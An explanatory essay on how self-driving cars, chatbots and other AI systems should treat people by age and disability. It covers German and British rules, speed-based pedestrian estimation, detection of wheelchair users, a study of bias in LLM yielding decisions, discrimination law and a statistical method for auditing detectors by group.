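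The commission reasons that it is acceptable for a car to reduce the number of people hurt, and compares this to vaccination. A general rule can be in everyone's interest if it lowers each person's risk equally and nobody knows in advance who will be harmed. A rule that favours the young doesn't meet these conditions, because older people know from the start that it will disadvantage them. The commission's members could not fully agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and it can't save them all.

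The ban on personal distinctions has since become law for driverless vehicles in Germany. Gesetze im Internet's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), the country's road traffic act as amended in May 2026, requires their accident-avoidance systems to give human life the highest priority. If a system cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

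Many people would prefer a different rule. In the Moral Machine, an online survey that Awad and colleagues reported in 2018, volunteers around the world made nearly 40 million choices about whom a driverless car should spare, and they tended to favour the young. This is evidence of opinion among people who chose to take part, but it doesn't establish what a car should do, just as a survey in favour of sparing the rich wouldn't.

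*Automated vehicles*, which sets out Britain's draft principles, asks self-driving vehicles to be considerate around children, older adults and disabled people. This requires some attention to age and disability, but the paper also tells the vehicles to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

The two approaches need not conflict, because they mostly apply at different times. A car that slows down outside a school lowers the risk to children without shifting it to anyone else. The German ban applies later, when the car can no longer avoid harm and could only move it from one person to another. The German commission wanted both kinds of protection, and in its fifth rule it asked for cars that drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.

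The boundary is less clear when a car passes between two people, such as a child standing on the right-hand kerb and an elderly cyclist riding on the left. Every extra centimetre the car gives the child leaves the cyclist with less room, which shifts a little risk from the child to the cyclist long before any crash. Slowing down reduces the risk to both. The car can then choose its position based on how each person is moving and how much room each needs, and justifying that choice doesn't require a judgment about whose life matters more.

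The British wording also has a gap. If a fleet of robotaxis cut injuries by 80% among adults and 40% among children, it would seem to comply, because no group's risk would have increased. The draft does not settle whether children should have to accept half the benefit. If they benefit less because the cars fail to detect them, it is hard to call the driving careful and competent.

### Measuring speed instead of guessing age

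Age partly predicts how fast people walk. Asher, Aresu and colleagues found in 2012 that men aged 65 and over in England walked at about 0.9 m/s on average, and women at about 0.8 m/s. Someone walking at 0.8 m/s needs 15 seconds to cross a 12-metre-wide crossing, compared with 10 seconds at 1.2 m/s.

A robotaxi that guessed pedestrians' crossing times from their age would wait five seconds too long for a brisk 75-year-old, which is harmless. But it would also predict that a 25-year-old with an injured knee would be across after 10 seconds, when he would still have four metres to go.

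The car can simply measure how fast each of them is walking. After two seconds, the slower walker has covered 1.6 metres and the faster one 2.4. Once it has measured that, knowing their ages adds very little. Suppose walking speeds within each age group typically vary by 0.25 m/s around the group's average, and the car's measurement is typically off by 0.1 m/s. The best estimate then combines the two:

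estimate = w × measured speed + (1 − w) × group average

w = 0.25² ÷ (0.25² + 0.1²) = 0.86

If the car measures a person's speed as 1.0 m/s, it should estimate 0.97 m/s for someone whose group averages 0.8 m/s, and 1.03 m/s for someone whose group averages 1.2 m/s. On the 12-metre crossing, the estimated times differ by about 0.7 seconds, compared with five seconds when the car had only the group averages. With either estimate, the car should wait until the person is out of its path before setting off, since people of any age can slow down or drop something halfway.

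A self-driving car can't measure a pedestrian's walking speed before they step off the kerb. It can assume they walk fast when estimating how soon they could be in front of it, and slowly when estimating how long they might stay there. This protects a young man with an injured knee as well as an older woman, without sorting them into groups.

### The child who has not moved yet

This approach works least well for a small child standing still at the kerb. She has no speed to measure and no history of erratic movement, but she is much more likely than an adult to run into the road.

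The car can't avoid the problem by treating everybody like a small child. Suppose that a child alone at the kerb runs out once in every 1,000 times a car passes, and an adult once in every 100,000. Slowing from 13 to 8 m/s over 50 metres adds 2.4 seconds to the trip. Slowing for every child would then add 40 minutes of delay for each time one runs out, which is easily worth it, but slowing for every adult would add 67 hours. These figures are invented, but good drivers slow down for a child and carry on past an adult because of some difference like this.

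So a car should use the fact that she is a child. The case for this is strong because the car uses the information only to take more care, and a mistake would delay its passengers by a few seconds. A very short adult mistaken for a child would get some extra room, which is unlikely to hurt them. It also matters that the car doesn't endanger somebody else in the process, for instance by swerving towards the cyclist.

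The car can go by the child's height and whether an adult is holding her hand. These are better guides than her face or her age in years, which the car doesn't need. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) describes a system that estimates ages from faces at work sites. On a set of African faces, it was wrong by 5.3 years on average, and by 4.6 years for children. The method didn't work at all for the youngest children. Brightening the image also made people appear 0.8 to 1.8 years younger. A car that relied on faces would do worst with the youngest children, whom it most needs to recognise.

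### Age limits on drivers and chatbot users

Restricting older people is much harder to defend than giving a child more room, because the restriction disadvantages the same people whose age triggers it. British drivers already have to renew their licences at 70 and every three years after that. A carmaker could go further and limit the speed of drivers over 80, or prevent them from driving at night.

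Suppose that 5% of drivers over 80 are unfit to drive, compared with 1% of younger drivers, and that one driver in 20 is over 80. Among 10,000 drivers, 500 are over 80, and 25 of those are unfit. Of the 9,500 younger drivers, 95 are unfit. A ban at 80 would take 475 capable people off the road and leave about four-fifths of the unfit drivers on it, even though drivers over 80 are five times as likely to be unfit.

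Crash death rates also make older people seem worse at driving than they are, because an 80-year-old is more likely than a 40-year-old to die in the same crash. Guohua Li, Elisa Braver and Li-Hui Chen estimated in 2003 that frailty explained 60% to 95% of older American drivers' higher death rate per mile.

Screening by age can even lead to deaths. Siren and Meng (2012) studied a Danish rule that made older drivers take a test of memory and thinking to renew their licences. The rule didn't reduce the number of older drivers in fatal crashes, and more older people died while walking or cycling, probably because some of them had given up driving for these less protected ways of travelling. The study compares periods before and after the rule, so it can't rule out other causes, but it shows why a restriction needs evidence that it makes people safer.

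Age, like a diagnosis of Parkinson's disease, is a poor guide to whether someone is fit to drive. A car that needs to judge fitness should measure how the person drives, using the same test and threshold for everyone. Older people may still fail a fair test more often, so the developer has to show that the test measures something driving requires.

Some chatbots now restrict users by estimated age. In January 2026, OpenAI began predicting which ChatGPT users are under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed, when the person is active and the age they have given. It limits the sensitive material those users see, and adults it mistakes for minors can prove their age with a selfie.

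Restricting users whom software judges to be under 18 is easier to justify than a speed limit for 80-year-olds. Laws and company policies already draw a line at 18, so the restriction depends on age itself, whereas no driver's ability changes on a particular birthday. A wrongly restricted adult can also usually correct the mistake in minutes. But age estimates are least reliable near the cutoff, where they matter most, as *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* notes about the legal working age. The software might misclassify an adult with a learning disability as a teenager because they write in short, simple sentences. To correct this, that person would have to hand over a photograph, which people whose writing looks more typical never have to do.

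### Movement that looks unusual to a model

Jutta Treviranus, a Canadian researcher in inclusive design, has described testing driving models with a friend who moves her wheelchair backwards by pushing with her feet. The models would have driven on and hit her. After their developers added more images of wheelchair users to the training data, the new models made the same error with greater confidence. Presumably they had learned that wheelchairs usually travel forwards. This is one anecdote about old software, but it shows why a larger dataset can fail someone who is unusual within her own group.

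Researchers have been filling gaps in the image data on people with mobility aids. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) notes that an earlier set of more than 17,000 images covers only indoor places such as hospitals. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) recorded volunteers outdoors with wheelchairs, canes and walkers. They use nine categories, including one for a person pushing an empty wheelchair. That category is useful for a car's detection system, which might otherwise locate the person in the seat instead of behind it.

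Wheelchairs vary a great deal. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, collected 467 images to test whether software can tell different kinds of wheelchair apart, so that automated vehicles can accommodate them. The software did well on clear images but worse on badly blurred ones, which a moving camera or a wet lens can produce.

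An agent can't tell what someone can do from the type of mobility aid they use. *Passable for Whom?* (2026) analyses answers from 135 people who looked at photographs of obstructed pavements and judged whether they could get past. At least 80% of an aid's users gave the same answer in only 36 of 260 combinations of photograph and aid. A wheelchair that plans routes should therefore learn from its own user. If it used the average answer from motorised wheelchair users, it would send some people into obstacles and deny others a route they could manage.

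Around a bystander, an agent can do what works for any unpredictable person: lower its confidence in its model of them and leave more room. This protects the woman who travels backwards even if nobody ever trains a model on her. The approach can still become unfair if the agent does more than keep clear. A shop robot that never approaches a man with cerebral palsy because it can't predict his walk gives him worse service every day. A robot that reports him to security as erratic wrongs him more seriously.

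Language models add another risk, because they can react to a description of someone as well as to how the person moves. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an AI model describe real scenes of pedestrians about to cross. They checked and edited the descriptions and kept 3,157. They then added a personal detail, such as an age or a disability, and asked four models whether the car should stop. One small model, Qwen-3, typically stopped about 70% of the time, but only 10% of the time for a pedestrian described as paralysed. Llama 3.1 stopped for that pedestrian 95% of the time and for people with other disabilities at least 99.6% of the time. GPT-4o stopped nearly always, and most of its differences weren't significant.

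Qwen-3's error may have come from the inference that a paralysed person can't step into the road, which would make it more a mistake of logic than of prejudice. But the pedestrian went on to cross in every scene, and a wheelchair user would be in the same danger whatever caused the error. The models tested are old or small, and no robotaxi is known to rely on them, so the result is mainly a reason to run the same test on newer models.

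On average, the models stopped more often when they had no personal details about the pedestrian, so Yoldas and colleagues suggest removing such details before the model decides. Without this step the details would probably get in, since the model that wrote the descriptions mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times without being asked. But the filter would have to be selective, because removing the fact that a pedestrian is a small child would remove the best reason for slowing down. A sensible filter would keep only height, position, speed and any mobility aid that affects movement.

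### Which discrimination laws apply

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 covers companies that provide services to the public, so it would apply to how a robotaxi company treats its passengers. A company that refused everyone over 80 would have to show that the refusal was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Act allows no such defence for treating someone worse because of the disability itself.

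Many cases of discrimination will be less direct. Suppose a robotaxi refuses passengers who slur their words, because they may be drunk. It will also turn away some people who have had a stroke. The company would have to justify the policy and make reasonable adjustments, such as letting passengers answer by text or speak to a human operator.

The Act protects the people detectors miss less well. Its ban on age discrimination in services doesn't protect anyone under 18. It is also doubtful whether a robotaxi provides a service to a pedestrian, so a child it failed to detect would probably have to rely on negligence and vehicle-safety law. Public bodies have a separate duty to consider equality in their work, which gives a regulator a reason to ask for test results by group before authorising a vehicle.

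American federal law treats disability and age separately. The Americans with Disabilities Act applies to private companies whose main business is transporting people, but it doesn't cover age. The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 covers only programmes that receive federal money, and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over. A privately funded robotaxi service that turned away older passengers might therefore break no federal age law, although state law could still forbid it. Germany's ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics is unusual because it governs the vehicle's software directly.

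### A test that a reviewer can run

A reviewer can test whether a detector fails some groups more than others without having the vehicle guess anyone's age in traffic. Only the test data needs group labels, ideally from people who have agreed to take part and described themselves. Audits that depend on the model's own guesses can fail. Yoldas and colleagues had to leave GPT-4o out of their image test because it refused to guess pedestrians' characteristics.

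The test has five steps:

1. Choose the groups in advance, for example children under 1.2 metres tall, adults over 75, and users of wheelchairs and walking frames.
2. Define a miss by its consequences. A person counts as missed if the system hasn't detected them by the time the car must start braking to stop short of them.
3. Compare the groups at the same distances, in the same light and with the same amount of the body hidden. Then repeat the comparison in the conditions each group actually meets, because matching removes some real disadvantages, such as being short enough for a parked car to hide.
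4. Work out how many people the test needs.
5. Report every group's miss rate and its gap from the comparison group, with the uncertainty in both.

For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates the reviewer wants to be able to tell apart. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none.

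| Adults missed | Children missed | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 44% | about 85 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 5% | 7% | about 2,200 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |

Li and colleagues found a gap so large that even a small test could detect it, but better detectors need much bigger tests. One of the four datasets, recorded at night, contained only 68 children. Even if a detector had found all 68, its true miss rate could still have been above 4%.

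The n in the formula is the number of people, not images. A detector that misses a child in one image tends to miss the same child in others, so extra images of the same child add less information than images of new children. If a camera takes 30 images of each of 100 children, and the correlation between images of one child is 0.5, the 3,000 images give about as much information as single images of 190 children (3,000 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.5)). Testing many groups also raises the risk of false alarms. With ten independent comparisons at a 5% significance threshold, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant by luck. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% largely fixes this, but requires about 70% more people.

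A reviewer should also set the largest acceptable gap in miss rates between groups before seeing the results, because a real difference can easily fail to reach statistical significance in a small test. Suppose the limit is two percentage points, and a detector misses 5% of 2,000 adults and 6% of 2,000 children. The difference isn't significant, but the 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.4 to 2.4 points, which extends past the limit, so the detector hasn't passed. With the same miss rates and 5,000 people in each group, the interval would run from 0.1 to 1.9 points, and the detector would pass even though the difference would be significant.
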